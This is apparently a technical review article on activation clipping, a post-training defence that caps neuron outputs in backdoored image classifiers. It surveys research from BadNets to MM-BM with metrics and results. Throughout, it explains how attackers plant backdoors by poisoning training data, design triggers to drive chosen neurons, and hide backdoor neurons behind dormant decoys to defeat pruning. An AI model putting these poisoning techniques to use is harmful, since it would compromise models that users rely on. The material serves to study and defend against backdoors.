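# Activation clipping as a defence against backdoored neural networks

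## Backdoored classifiers and what a cap on activations does

Activation clipping puts an upper limit, or cap, on the output of each neuron in a trained neural network. Researchers proposed it as a defence against backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a trained model produce an output chosen by an attacker whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs, the model behaves as its user expects. Clipping is based on the hope that triggers work by driving a few neurons to abnormally large values. If they do, capping those values should disable the backdoor and leave ordinary behaviour mostly unchanged.

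Most of the research concerns classifiers, networks that sort inputs, usually images, into a fixed list of classes. In the field's standard example, from *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to recognise US traffic signs but to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign if it had a yellow square on it, about the size of a Post-it note. Speed limit is the target class, the label the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive.

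The attacker plants the backdoor by poisoning the training data. They pick some of the training images, paste the trigger onto a copy of each, give the copies the target label and add them to the training set. Training then proceeds much as usual, adjusting the network to reproduce the labels. In the altered copies, only the trigger reliably accompanies the wrong label, so the network learns to link the two as well as learning the ordinary task.

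An attacker can plant a backdoor with very few poisoned images. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues attacked face recognition systems with about 50 poisoned images in a training set of some 600,000, and the systems then assigned more than 90% of triggered inputs to the target class. Their attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data. Later attacks have used subtler triggers, such as a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image or a slight warping of it, and "clean-label" attacks leave the labels of the poisoned images correct.

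Testing a model before using it fails to catch the backdoor because the test images contain no triggers. The sign classifier with the yellow-square backdoor had an average accuracy of 89.3% on clean images, compared with 90.0% for one trained without the backdoor, yet it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was lower, at 82.9% compared with 88.3%, but a user would need the clean network to see the difference, and could then use that network instead.

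### Layers, activations and logits

A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron outputs one number for a given input, its activation. To get the activations of a layer, the network multiplies the activations of the previous layer by a table of weights, adds a constant for each neuron and passes each result through a fixed function φ:

a_i = φ(W_i · a_(i−1) + b_i)

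Here a_i is the list of activations in layer i, W_i holds the weights and b_i the constants. Training sets the weights and the constants. The last layer gives one score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit is the network's answer. (A further step turns logits into probabilities, without changing their order.)

The usual choice for φ in image classifiers is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Its output has no upper limit. A neuron whose output never exceeds 4 on ordinary photographs may reach 12 on some other input, and the next layer will multiply that 12 by its weights just as it would the 4.

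Gu and colleagues explain that an attacker would ideally use two networks side by side, one for the task and one to detect the trigger, with a final layer that lets the second override the first. The user usually fixes the architecture, however, so the attacker has to fit the trigger detector into the same set of neurons that performs the task. The first studies of backdoor neurons measured how far the detector relies on separate neurons within that set.

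### The defender's position

Activation clipping is a post-training defence, which someone without the training data applies to a finished model. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% proposed post-training defences.

In *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022), the defender can open the model and read its activations but has no training set, either because the supplier keeps it private or because the system is old and the data are long gone. The defender also has no trustworthy model for the same task, and doesn't know what the trigger is or whether there is a backdoor at all. Detecting a backdoor is itself hard, and the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which closes a research programme on hidden backdoors, still calls for more work on both detection and repair. A defender may therefore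 end up clipping models that nobody has attacked, which can reduce their accuracy without any benefit. Abad and colleagues found that most papers on defences do not discuss what happens in that case.

The defender does have a clean set, a small collection of trigger-free examples with their correct labels. Its size and source vary. Wang and colleagues ran their main repair experiments with 20 images per class, or 200 images for the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 image collection. *UNIT* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender 5% of the clean training data, or 2,500 images on CIFAR-10. That is a looser reading of "no training data", and Abad and colleagues regard access to clean training images as unrealistic for models that circulate among large numbers of users. They prefer to assume fresh examples of the same kind. The size of the set matters for clipping because the defender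 has to use it to estimate how large an activation can get on trigger-free inputs, and the largest value among 200 images will often be lower than the largest value in ordinary use.

### Measuring a repair

Three metrics describe how well a defence works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs the model classifies correctly. Poisoned-sample accuracy, called robust accuracy in some papers, is the share of triggered inputs the model still classifies correctly.

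A defence should lower the ASR, but it can do so by making the model useless on clean inputs too. A model that guesses at random among a hundred classes has an ASR of about 1%. Some existing defences came close to this when Abad and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, against a difficult clean-label trigger. The defences that lowered the ASR most had clean accuracy in single digits. Yet the papers in their survey reported the ASR more often than clean accuracy. At AI conferences, about 65% of papers reported the ASR and 48% reported clean accuracy; at security conferences, the figures were about 80% and 39%.

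High clean accuracy shows that the model still works on ordinary inputs, but it does not show whether triggered inputs are classified correctly. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that ASR and poisoned-sample accuracy can add up to at most 100% if images that already belong to the target class are excluded. The remainder is the share of triggered inputs assigned to a class that is neither the attacker's nor the true one. In *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023), a defence that adds a check on each input to the clipping cut the ASR of a chessboard trigger on CIFAR-10 to 0.45% on average, with clean accuracy at 89%. Poisoned-sample accuracy was 67%, so about a third of the triggered images had moved from the target class to another wrong class. This is partly because, when the check flags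 an input, the defence rules out the original network's answer, which excludes the target class but does not identify which of the other nine is right.

Across the many pairs of attacks and defences that Wu and colleagues compared, this remainder grew with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10, which has 10, to Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. They infer that the true label is harder to recover when there are more candidates. That is probably right, but an undamaged classifier of the type they used labels only 58% of clean Tiny ImageNet pictures correctly, so a good part of the remainder there would exist without any attack. Poisoned-sample accuracy is therefore best compared with clean accuracy rather than with 100%.

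Clean accuracy can hide damage to a single class because it averages over classes. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a repaired CIFAR-100 classifier with an ASR of 0.05% and a clean accuracy 0.72 points higher than before the repair, but one class had lost between 24 and 26 points in each of three runs. With 100 classes of equal size, a 25-point loss in one class lowers the average by only a quarter of a point, which small gains in other classes can easily offset. This repair retrained the weights, so the figures do not carry over to clipping, but averaging can hide such a loss under any defence.

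### What a cap does

Let a be a neuron's activation on some input and c the neuron's cap. Clipping replaces a with

min(a, c)

and passes the result on to the next layer. An activation of 3 under a cap of 4 stays 3; an activation of 12 becomes 4. Every weight stays as it was. This separates clipping from fine-tuning, which retrains the weights, and from pruning, which removes a neuron altogether along with any honest work it did. It also means that the backdoor is still in the model. Anyone who runs the same weights without the caps has it back.

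If every cap is at least as high as the largest activation its neuron reaches on the clean set, the clipped network gives exactly the same outputs on that set as the original. Lower caps change some activations on clean inputs, and changes in one layer affect the next. Clipping methods differ mainly in how they choose the caps.

Cheng and colleagues state the usual view that backdoored models contain neurons whose activations are significantly higher on triggered inputs than on clean ones. Clipping relies on a somewhat stronger claim, the large-activation premise, which has two parts. First, a trigger drives some neurons well above the values they reach on clean inputs. Second, this excess is what makes the target class win. The first part is false of any backdoored model in which the attack succeeds while triggered activations stay within the clean range. The second is false if the activations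 leave that range but the target class still wins once the excess is removed. A researcher who knows the trigger can check both parts.

There is a decent argument that the trigger should have a large effect on the logits. In *MM-BD*, Wang and colleagues consider a classifier with no hidden layers, whose logits are weighted sums of the pixels, and suppose that it fits every training label by a margin of at least τ. On a clean image from the source class, which the attacker wants misclassified, the source logit then exceeds the target logit by at least τ. Once the trigger is added and the label changed, the target logit must exceed the source logit by at least τ. The underlying image is the same, so the trigger alone must shift the difference between the two logits by at least 2τ. They add that training tends to overfit to the trigger and exaggerate its effect, because the trigger is the same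 in every poisoned image, whereas birds or lorries vary.

This argument puts a lower bound on the total swing in the logits, but it doesn't bound the contribution of any one neuron. For example, a classifier might have two classes and three neurons in its last hidden layer, with a source logit of 2·a1 and a target logit of a2 + a3. On clean data, a2 and a3 never exceed 4, so the defender caps both at 4. A clean source image gives a1 = 3 and a2 = a3 = 0.5, and each of two triggers changes a2 or a3 while a1 stays at 3.

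| Input | a2 | a3 | Source logit | Target logit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean source image | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 1 | source |
| Trigger A, no caps | 12 | 0.5 | 6 | 12.5 | target |
| Trigger A, caps at 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 6 | 4.5 | source |
| Trigger B, no caps | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6 | 7 | target |
| Trigger B, caps at 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6 | 7 | target |

Trigger A fits the premise. It sends a2 to 12, three times the clean maximum, and the cap removes enough of the excess to restore the correct class. But the capped neuron is still at 4, eight times its value on the clean image, and the source class now wins by only 1.5, down from 5. If the image had been less typical of its class, with a1 = 2, the source logit would have been 4 and the target would have won despite the cap.

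Trigger B works by moderately raising two activations, a2 and a3. Each stays within the range it reaches on clean data, but it is unusual for both to be fairly high on an image that clearly belongs to the source class. A cap does not prevent this combination because it limits each neuron separately.

If the defender lowers both caps to 2.5, the target logit cannot exceed 5 and trigger B fails. But the lower caps can also cause errors on clean images. Suppose a clean image of the target class has a1 = 2.5, a2 = 4 and a3 = 2. Without caps, the network classifies it correctly, with a target logit of 6 against a competing logit of 5. With the lower caps, the target logit drops to 4.5 and the network misclassifies the image.

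Real triggers differ in the same way. In their 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues compared activations on clean and triggered images and found that a small patch pasted onto the picture raised activations far more than the chessboard trigger did. The chessboard still fooled the undefended network just as reliably, with an attack success rate above 99%.

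## The idea of backdoor neurons, 2017 to 2022

The large-activation premise grew out of experiments that compared how single neurons behave on clean and triggered inputs. These experiments bear on three easily confused claims about backdoor neurons. The first is that their activations are at or near zero on clean inputs. The second is that adding the trigger changes their activations a great deal, up or down. The third is that the trigger raises their activations above the largest value they reach on clean inputs. Only the third would justify a cap, because a cap at the clean maximum does not change activations below it.

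Four invented neurons show how the properties come apart.

| Neuron | Clean average | Clean maximum | With trigger | Quiet | Sensitive | Above clean range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.2 | 20 | 15 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 12 | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | no | yes | no |

Capping each neuron at its clean maximum would hold neuron 1 at 0 and neuron 3 at 4, and would not affect the other two. Neuron 2 could be silent on 99 of 100 clean images and reach 20 on the other. Its average is low enough to call it quiet, but the 15 it reaches with the trigger is still within its clean range. The claims look the same for neuron 1 because a neuron that is at zero on every clean input goes out of range whenever it responds to the trigger. But the early studies measured quietness by average activation, which can be low even when the maximum is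 high.

Most of the networks in these studies are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across the image and produces a map with one activation for each position. The map is called a channel, and several of the papers below call a whole channel a neuron.

### Neurons that are quiet on clean inputs

Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that seemed dedicated to recognising the trigger in a backdoored classifier of handwritten digits. The trigger was one bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the corner of the image. They found no such filters in their backdoored traffic sign network. They think this is partly because signs, and the trigger stickers on them, appear at many sizes and angles, so the network has to build up its trigger detector over several layers.

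The detector appeared in the last convolutional layer instead. Gu and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over clean images and over triggered images. They found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. The trigger left the other neurons unaffected. These three groups were therefore quiet on clean images and sensitive to the trigger, at least on average.

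Gu and colleagues also tested whether the size of the backdoor neurons' activations mattered. They multiplied the neurons' incoming weights by a factor k, then retrained the network's final layers on clean Swedish traffic signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The Swedish network classified 61.6% of triggered signs correctly with k = 1, 45.1% with k = 20 and 30.8% with k = 100. Stronger activations did more damage, which suggests that limiting them could help. But accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3% and then 59.4%. The amplified neurons must have been active on some clean Swedish signs, since neurons that always output zero would not have affected the retraining.

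Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, turned quietness into a defence. The defender runs the network on clean inputs, records each neuron's average activation in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest average. The defender stops when clean accuracy has dropped by more than a set amount, four percentage points in their experiments. They tried this on three backdoored networks:

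- In a face recognition network with a pair of sunglasses as the trigger, the ASR fell from 99% to 0%.
- In a network that recognised spoken digits, with a noise pattern as the trigger, it fell from 77% to 13%.
- In a traffic sign network with a Post-it note as the trigger, it fell from 98% to 35%. Any wrong answer counted as a success for this attack, so it was harder to stop.

The backdoors kept working until the defender had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. Many of the neurons removed early were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs. A low average activation therefore narrows the search for backdoor neurons but does not identify them.

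A backdoor also does not need dormant neurons. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built an attack in which the attacker trains a clean network, removes its dormant neurons and trains the backdoor into those that remain. The attacker then puts the removed neurons back, with their biases lowered so that they stay dormant. A defender who prunes by average activation removes these decoys first. On the face recognition network, the attack success rate fell only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. The researchers proposed briefly retraining the pruned network on clean data. This combination, called fine-pruning, is one of the defences compared with clipping in later work.

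In discussing this attack, they came close to stating the large-activation premise. They raised the possibility that a backdoor could depend on how strongly a neuron fires rather than on which neurons fire, since a ReLU's output has no upper limit. They also suggested that a backdoor could work by suppressing neurons that are active on clean inputs. A cap would not help against suppression, because it can only lower an activation.

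### Large values by design

*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes an early attack whose trigger is designed to drive neurons to very large values. The attacker has a finished model but none of its training data. The attacker chooses the trigger's shape and position, such as a small logo, then picks a neuron in one of the middle layers, preferring one with large incoming weights. An optimisation procedure adjusts the pixels inside the shape to bring the neuron's activation as close as possible to a high target value. The attacker then makes substitute training images by a similar procedure, stamps the trigger on copies of them, and retrains the later layers to link the neuron's high activation to the target class.

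In a face recognition network, this procedure raised the activation of one well-connected neuron from 0 to 107.06 but left that of a randomly chosen neuron at 0. After retraining, the network assigned 91.6% of stamped images from its original data to the target class when the attack used the well-connected neuron, and 47.4% when it used the random one. The large activation clearly helped, but the attacker had produced it before teaching the network any backdoor. The result therefore does not show that ordinary poisoning, with a trigger chosen for its appearance, would produce a large activation.

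Liu, Ma and colleagues had also tried starting from an arbitrary trigger, such as a company logo. They stamped it on images, looked for neurons whose activations changed by more than a threshold, and strengthened the connections from those neurons to the output. The resulting face recognition network had only 65% accuracy on the original data and 64% success on stamped images. They explain that often many neurons respond a little to an arbitrary trigger, but none is much more relevant to it than the rest or has a strong effect.

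This finding concerns a network that was never trained on the trigger, so it may not be the evidence against the premise that it appears to be. In the BadNets experiments, the network was trained on triggered images, which would encourage it to develop neurons that detect the trigger. The two findings are compatible if poisoning creates specialised neurons that a clean network lacks. Together, they suggest that whether specialised neurons form depends on how the attacker installs the backdoor, which a defender usually doesn't know.

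Several of the same researchers then asked whether a defender could find a backdoor by exciting neurons directly. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, a method whose name stands for artificial brain stimulation, run the network on a clean image and hold every neuron in a layer at its observed value except one. They vary that neuron's activation v and record the logit Z_t of each class t. For each class, they compute

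lift_t = min over images x of [max over v of Z_t(v, x) − Z_t(x)]

where Z_t(x) is the ordinary logit and the images come from classes other than t. Taking the minimum over images picks out neurons that promote the class whatever the picture shows. The score of a neuron is its largest lift minus its second largest, because a backdoor neuron should favour one class, whereas an ordinary feature may favour several.

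A high score only makes a neuron suspect, so the method tests the ten highest-scoring neurons further. For each one, it searches for an input pattern that raises the neuron's activation while leaving the others in its layer roughly unchanged. If stamping this pattern on clean images reliably makes the model assign them to one class, the model probably has a backdoor.

Liu, Lee and colleagues tested 177 backdoored models and 144 clean ones, covering seven architectures and six datasets. In most groups of backdoored models, the reconstructed patterns changed the classification of all or nearly all clean images. The lowest figure was 77%, while the highest for a clean model was 80%. Some of the patterns that worked on clean models resembled antlers and caused other images to be classified as "deer", so an ordinary feature can also strongly influence classification.

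These results support the second part of the large-activation premise, that one neuron's activation can make the network predict the target class. They are weaker evidence for the first part, that the trigger pushes the neuron's activation beyond its clean range. In the paper's illustration, a neuron has an activation of 20 on a clean image, and the network predicts the target class when the activation is near 70. But the method looks for any interval of values that promotes a class, and that interval need not lie above the neuron's clean maximum.

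The paper reports large increases in activation. For one architecture on CIFAR-10, the increase was 102 times the original value for backdoor neurons, compared with 7.6 times for other candidates. For another architecture, the figures were 4.86 and 0.83. However, these figures come from the reconstructed patterns, and the search that produced those patterns was explicitly designed to raise the neuron's activation.

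The method also assumes that exciting one neuron is enough to reveal the backdoor. This held in all the models tested, but Liu, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it might fail if an attacker made several neurons work together. They also trained backdoored networks with a penalty on the difference between clean and triggered activations. In some of these networks, the penalised difference came close to zero while the attack still succeeded every time. The method could still detect them by examining 40 candidate neurons instead of ten. These results show that an attack can work without large absolute changes in activation. They do not prove that the triggered values stayed within the clean range, because a small absolute change may still be large for a neuron whose activations are all small.

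### How far the trigger moves each neuron

Two papers from 2022 measured the trigger's effect more systematically. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022), the central measurement is the trigger-activated change. For channel k in layer l, it is

TAC_k = average over clean images x of ‖F_k(x) − F_k(δ(x))‖

where F_k(x) is the channel's map of values for image x, δ(x) is the same image with the trigger, and the double bars denote the Euclidean distance between the two maps. In a ResNet-18, a common image classifier with 18 layers, trained on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets trigger, a few channels in some layers had far higher values than the rest.

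A defender cannot compute this quantity without knowing the trigger, so Zheng and colleagues looked for a substitute in the weights. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. If a small patch greatly alters a channel, the channel must have a large Lipschitz constant. The exact constant is hard to calculate, but it cannot exceed

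σ(W_k) · σ(W_1) · σ(W_2) · … · σ(W_(l−1))

Here W_k holds the channel's own weights, the other terms are the weights of the earlier layers, and σ is the largest factor by which a set of weights can stretch the difference between two inputs. All channels in a layer share the terms for earlier layers, so σ(W_k) is enough to rank the channels. The defence removes channels whose σ(W_k) is more than u standard deviations above the layer's mean, with u = 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny ImageNet.

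It needs no data. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, it reduced the average ASR from 98.72% to 2.81% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.67 points. On Tiny ImageNet, it reduced the average ASR from 97.47% to 1.89% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.04 points.

This is good evidence that backdoor channels are sensitive, but it doesn't show that they leave their clean range, because the measure is a distance and ignores the direction of change. A drop from 8 to 3 counts as much as a rise from 8 to 13. Zheng and colleagues also take F_k before the ReLU, so a change from −9 to −1 counts as 8 even though the ReLU turns both values into zero. The defence removes the suspect channels altogether, so it would work equally well whether their triggered values were extreme or ordinary.

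The same group gave a definition of a backdoor neuron based on its effect. Zheng, Tang and colleagues, in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, also from 2022, start with the backdoor loss L, which measures how far the network's answers on triggered images are from the true labels. The sensitivity of a neuron is

α = L(network) − L(network without the neuron)

and a backdoor neuron is one for which α exceeds a chosen threshold. Removing such a neuron brings the network's answers on triggered images closer to the truth. The definition makes no reference to the neuron's activation on clean images, or to whether the trigger raises or lowers it.

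They then compared the values of such neurons before the ReLU, taking the largest value in each channel's map. They used backdoored ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 images with and without the trigger. The two sets of values were almost identical for an ordinary neuron and clearly different for a typical backdoor neuron. The researchers modelled each set as a bell curve and assumed that the two means are far apart in backdoor neurons and close together in all others.

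Their defence for someone with a clean set uses a record that many networks keep. Batch normalisation layers, which rescale values during training, store a running mean and variance for each channel. If the training data contained triggered images, the stored figures reflect the mixture. With 10% poisoned images, as in their experiments, a channel whose values average 5 higher on triggered images would have a stored mean about 0.5 above its clean mean. The defender compares the stored mean m and standard deviation s with the values μ and σ measured on clean images:

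D = log(s/σ) + (σ² + (μ − m)²)/(2s²) − 1/2

and removes channels with unusually large D. Using 500 clean images, this reduced the ASR of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from at least 93.89% to at most 7.03%, and clean accuracy fell by less than one point. Ten images were enough against three of the attacks. A trigger that imitates a reflection in glass needed more, possibly because its two sets of values lie closer together. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR of that trigger was still 23.79% after the repair.

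The formula squares the difference between the means, so the direction of the shift again doesn't matter. Even a clear upward shift need not take a neuron out of its clean range. Suppose its values follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 2 for clean images and on 4 for triggered ones. The largest of 1,000 clean values will typically be about 5.2. A cap at that level would leave nearly nine in ten triggered values unchanged, even though the means are two standard deviations apart.

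### Evidence for unusually high values

Cheng, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) came closer to measuring the peak strength of the response. They compared three summaries of a channel's activation map: its largest value, the sum of its values, and the square root of the sum of their squares. Backdoor attacks affected the largest value most. A small patch could well have this effect, because it occupies only a few positions in the map and would produce a local spike that barely changes the total.

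They proposed removing neurons on the basis of this peak. When Zheng and colleagues tested the method for their paper on pre-activation distributions, it left the ASR between 88% and 100% for six of the seven attacks on CIFAR-10. This is evidence against using the peak to find backdoor neurons, but it does not show how high those neurons' activations rise on triggered images, because the method could have removed the wrong neurons even if the right ones reach extreme values.

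Direct comparisons of clean and triggered inputs tend to show higher activations on the triggered ones. *CatchBackdoor* (2021) reports that neurons' activations increased significantly when triggered examples set off the backdoor, and that the trigger's size and position made little difference. *UNIT* selected the backdoor neurons of ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 and recorded their activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images. The activations were significantly greater on the triggered images, while a clean model showed no such difference.

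Justifying a cap requires this kind of evidence, which shows the direction of the change as well as its size. But Cheng and colleagues displayed the separation after combining the activations of many neurons into a few measures. Two groups of images can be far apart on such measures even if each neuron stays below its maximum on clean images.

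## The first learned caps, 2022

Wang, Xiang and colleagues gave a reason to expect large activations and built a defence on it in *Universal Post-Training Backdoor Detection* (2022). They later renamed the paper *MM-BD* and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. Its detector, also called MM-BD, checks for signs of a backdoor without using any data. Its repair method, MM-BM (maximum-margin backdoor mitigation), learns a set of caps from a few clean images. Both methods are based on the same account of how training responds to a trigger.

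### Overfitting to the trigger

Wang and colleagues expect the network to overfit to the trigger because it stays the same across the poisoned images, while the features of ordinary classes vary. In their account, neurons that favour the target class reach abnormally large activations, which raise the target logit, and the logits of the other classes fall.

Both effects increase the margin of the target class. If g_k(x) is the logit of class k on input x, the margin of class k is

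g_k(x) − max over j ≠ k of g_j(x)

The maximum margin of a class is the largest value this difference can reach on any input, including images that look like noise. Wang and colleagues predict that the target class will have a much larger maximum margin than the other classes.

They illustrated this with a toy problem that had two-dimensional inputs and three classes of 500 training points each. They added 10 poisoned points in one run and 100 in another. Both networks classified nearly 91% of clean points correctly, and the attack succeeded 92% of the time with 10 poisoned points and 99% with 100. In both networks, the target class had an abnormally large maximum margin, and the effect was clearer with 100 poisoned points.

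They also compared a clean CIFAR-10 classifier with a backdoored one whose target class was "deer". For each classifier, they searched for the input with the highest deer logit, without trying to lower the other logits. The other logits were still much lower in the backdoored classifier than in the clean one. This supports the second effect, though it comes from a single pair of networks.

An experiment on handwritten digits is a stricter test of the explanation. Images of the same digit look very similar, so a repeated trigger stands out less than it would among photographs. If the explanation is right, the backdoor should be hardest to detect when all the poisoned images come from one source class, and easier when they come from several. The detector found 1 of 10 backdoored models with one source class, 4 of 10 with two, 6 of 10 with three and 8 of 10 with nine. This trend is in the predicted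 direction, but part of it could have another cause, because a trigger that works on nine classes has to outweigh nine different logits.

Even so, the overfitting account is a hypothesis about what training tends to do, and *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) still describes it as one.

### The linear argument

In symbols, let the logits of a linear classifier be g_k(x) = w_k·x + b_k, where w_k holds the weights for class k and b_k is a constant. The attacker adds a fixed pattern v to an image x from source class s, with target class t. The 2τ argument assumes that the classifier fits both versions of the image by at least τ:

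g_s(x) − g_t(x) ≥ τ

g_t(x + v) − g_s(x + v) ≥ τ

Adding the two lines cancels the image and the constants, leaving

(w_t − w_s)·v ≥ 2τ

For an ordinary image of the target class, the same assumption guarantees a lead of only τ over the source class.

The 2τ shift holds for any classifier that fits both versions of the image, whether or not it is linear. In a linear classifier the shift is the same for every image, so the trigger would also add 2τ to an image that already belongs to the target class, raising its lead over the source class from at least τ to at least 3τ. In a deep network, the trigger's effect could level off on such an image, and the maximum margin might then not be unusually large.

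The derivation also assumes that the trigger adds the same vector v to every image. A patch replaces pixels and a warp moves them, so the change either one makes depends on the image. The inequality still holds for each poisoned image separately, but v varies between images.

A more serious weakness is that 2τ and τ are both lower bounds. If τ is 5, the trigger must shift the logits by at least 10, but ordinary images of the target class, or any other class, could still have margins of 20. The derivation therefore does not show that the target class will stand out. To show that, Wang and colleagues need the separate claim that networks exaggerate whatever is repeated.

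The argument also leaves individual neurons unconstrained, because in a deep network the shift is a sum over the last hidden layer:

Σ_j (w_tj − w_sj) · Δa_j ≥ 2τ

Here Δa_j is the trigger's effect on the activation of neuron j, and w_tj and w_sj are the weights connecting that neuron to the two logits. Suppose 2τ is 10 and every weight difference is 0.5. A single neuron's activation would have to rise by 20 to produce the shift, but a hundred neurons could produce it if each activation rose by 0.2.

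### How MM-BM chooses its caps

Wang and colleagues want the caps to be as low as possible without costing much accuracy. Let z_l be the list of caps in layer l and Z the full set of caps. They state the problem as

minimise ‖z_2‖ + … + ‖z_L‖

subject to: the capped network classifies at least a share π of the clean set correctly

The double bars denote the Euclidean length of each list, and L is the last hidden layer. In the experiments, π is 0.95. The clean set contains only images that the original network classifies correctly, so the caps may cause errors on up to 5% of them.

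Accuracy is awkward to optimise because it changes in jumps, when an image switches class. MM-BM therefore uses gradient descent, which lowers a quantity by repeated small steps, on a smoother loss:

Loss = average over clean images x and classes k of [ḡ_k(x; Z) − g_k(x)]² + λ · (‖z_2‖ + … + ‖z_L‖)

where ḡ_k is the logit of the capped network. The first term penalises any change to the clean logits, and the second penalises high caps. (The 2022 version prints a minus sign in front of the average. This must be a slip, since the procedure would then reward changes to the clean logits.)

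If the loss matched labels instead of logits, the procedure could keep increasing the logit of the correct class and overfit to a small clean set. Matching the original logits prevents this, but it assumes that the backdoor has little influence on clean images.

While a cap is above every clean activation of its neuron, it has no effect on the first term, and the second term lowers it. Once the cap starts to clip clean activations, the first term counteracts the second, so the cap settles somewhat below the clean maximum. If a neuron is always at zero on the clean set, the cap falls to zero, which amounts to pruning the neuron.

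The weight λ sets the balance between clean accuracy and low caps, and the procedure adjusts it automatically. It starts with loose caps, for example 100 for every neuron, and a small λ, for example 0.1. After each gradient step, it checks accuracy on the clean set. If accuracy is at least π, it multiplies λ by a factor α greater than 1, which tightens the caps. Otherwise, it divides λ by α. The aim is to end with the lowest caps that keep accuracy at or above π. A wide range of values for α gave good results, though very large ones could harm the repair. Wang and colleagues recommend a small α when the defender has no spare images for checking the result.

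Two choices greatly reduce the number of caps to learn. First, all neurons in a channel share a cap, on the grounds that a filter should produce the same range of values at every position. A layer with 64 filters and 32 × 32 positions has 65,536 neurons but needs only 64 caps. Second, the experiments cap only a few layers, which on CIFAR-10 were the 1st, 5th and 9th convolutional layers of a ResNet-18. Wang and colleagues call this choice of layers near the input arbitrary but found it sufficient.

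### Results

The main experiment used five triggers on CIFAR-10:

- The chessboard raises every second pixel of the whole image by 3 on a scale of 0 to 255.
- The one-pixel trigger raises a single pixel by 75.
- The BadNets patch replaces a 3 × 3 square with random noise.
- The single-colour patch replaces a square of the same size with one colour.
- The blended patch mixes a 3 × 3 noise pattern faintly into the image.

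Each trigger came in two settings, one with a single source class and one with all nine classes other than the target. The 2022 version describes ten attacks for each of the ten combinations of trigger and setting, with one classifier trained per attack. MM-BM then learned its caps from 20 clean images per class. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for one source class and the second is for nine.

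| Trigger | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 99.9 / 99.9 | 99.4 / 99.5 | 0.9 / 0.4 |
| One pixel | 91.1 / 91.3 | 7.8 / 9.0 | 4.4 / 2.8 |
| BadNets patch | 99.4 / 99.9 | 3.1 / 1.8 | 4.4 / 1.0 |
| Single-colour patch | 97.8 / 98.4 | 12.2 / 5.0 | 1.5 / 1.6 |
| Blended patch | 96.4 / 96.9 | 10.8 / 9.9 | 2.6 / 0.7 |

This is a strong result against the four local triggers for so little data. Fine-pruning used 500 images per class and left their average ASR between 61% and 90%. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-pruning failed because no group of neurons served only the backdoor. If so, the local triggers may have worked by raising the activations of neurons that are also active on clean images. A cap can limit such a neuron's activation without removing the neuron.

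The low attack success rate (ASR) does not by itself prove that the trigger pushes activations above the clean range; evidence for that has to come from the activations themselves. MM-BM lowers its caps below the clean maximum, so it can also block triggers that stay within the clean range, provided that the network still classifies ordinary images accurately enough after clipping.

More clean images helped against the local triggers. With 50 images per class, the attack success rate fell clearly in the three groups of attacks that Wang and colleagues examined, especially for the single-colour patch with one source class. The rate was fairly low even with 10 images per class.

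In a separate experiment with 500 images per class, Wang and colleagues applied MM-BM and then fine-pruning. The average ASR for the four local triggers fell to between 1.2% and 2.4%, but for the chessboard it was still 55% with one source class and 53% with nine. The standard deviations were 40 and 36 points, so the averages are poor predictors of the result for any particular model.

They present the combination as reducing even the chessboard's ASR, but fine-pruning seems to account for the reduction. Fine-pruning alone, with the same number of images, brought the chessboard's ASR to 32% and 52%, also with very wide spreads, and there is no sign that adding the caps helped. A moderate increase in data did not make clipping alone effective either. When Wang and colleagues reran MM-BM with 50 images per class in 2023, the chessboard's ASR still averaged 82%.

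Neural attention distillation fine-tunes a copy of the model, then trains the original to match the copy's activations. With 250 images per class, it reduced the chessboard backdoor's attack success rate to about 3%, but it also lowered clean accuracy by nine to ten percentage points.

Results on other image datasets followed a similar pattern. MM-BM cut the ASR of the BadNets patch from 99.8% to 1.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 97.8% to 1.3% on Tiny ImageNet. On German traffic signs, the ASR fell from 100% to 1.5% for the blended patch, from 99.2% to 26.8% for the one-pixel trigger, and only from 99.8% to 78.2% for the chessboard.

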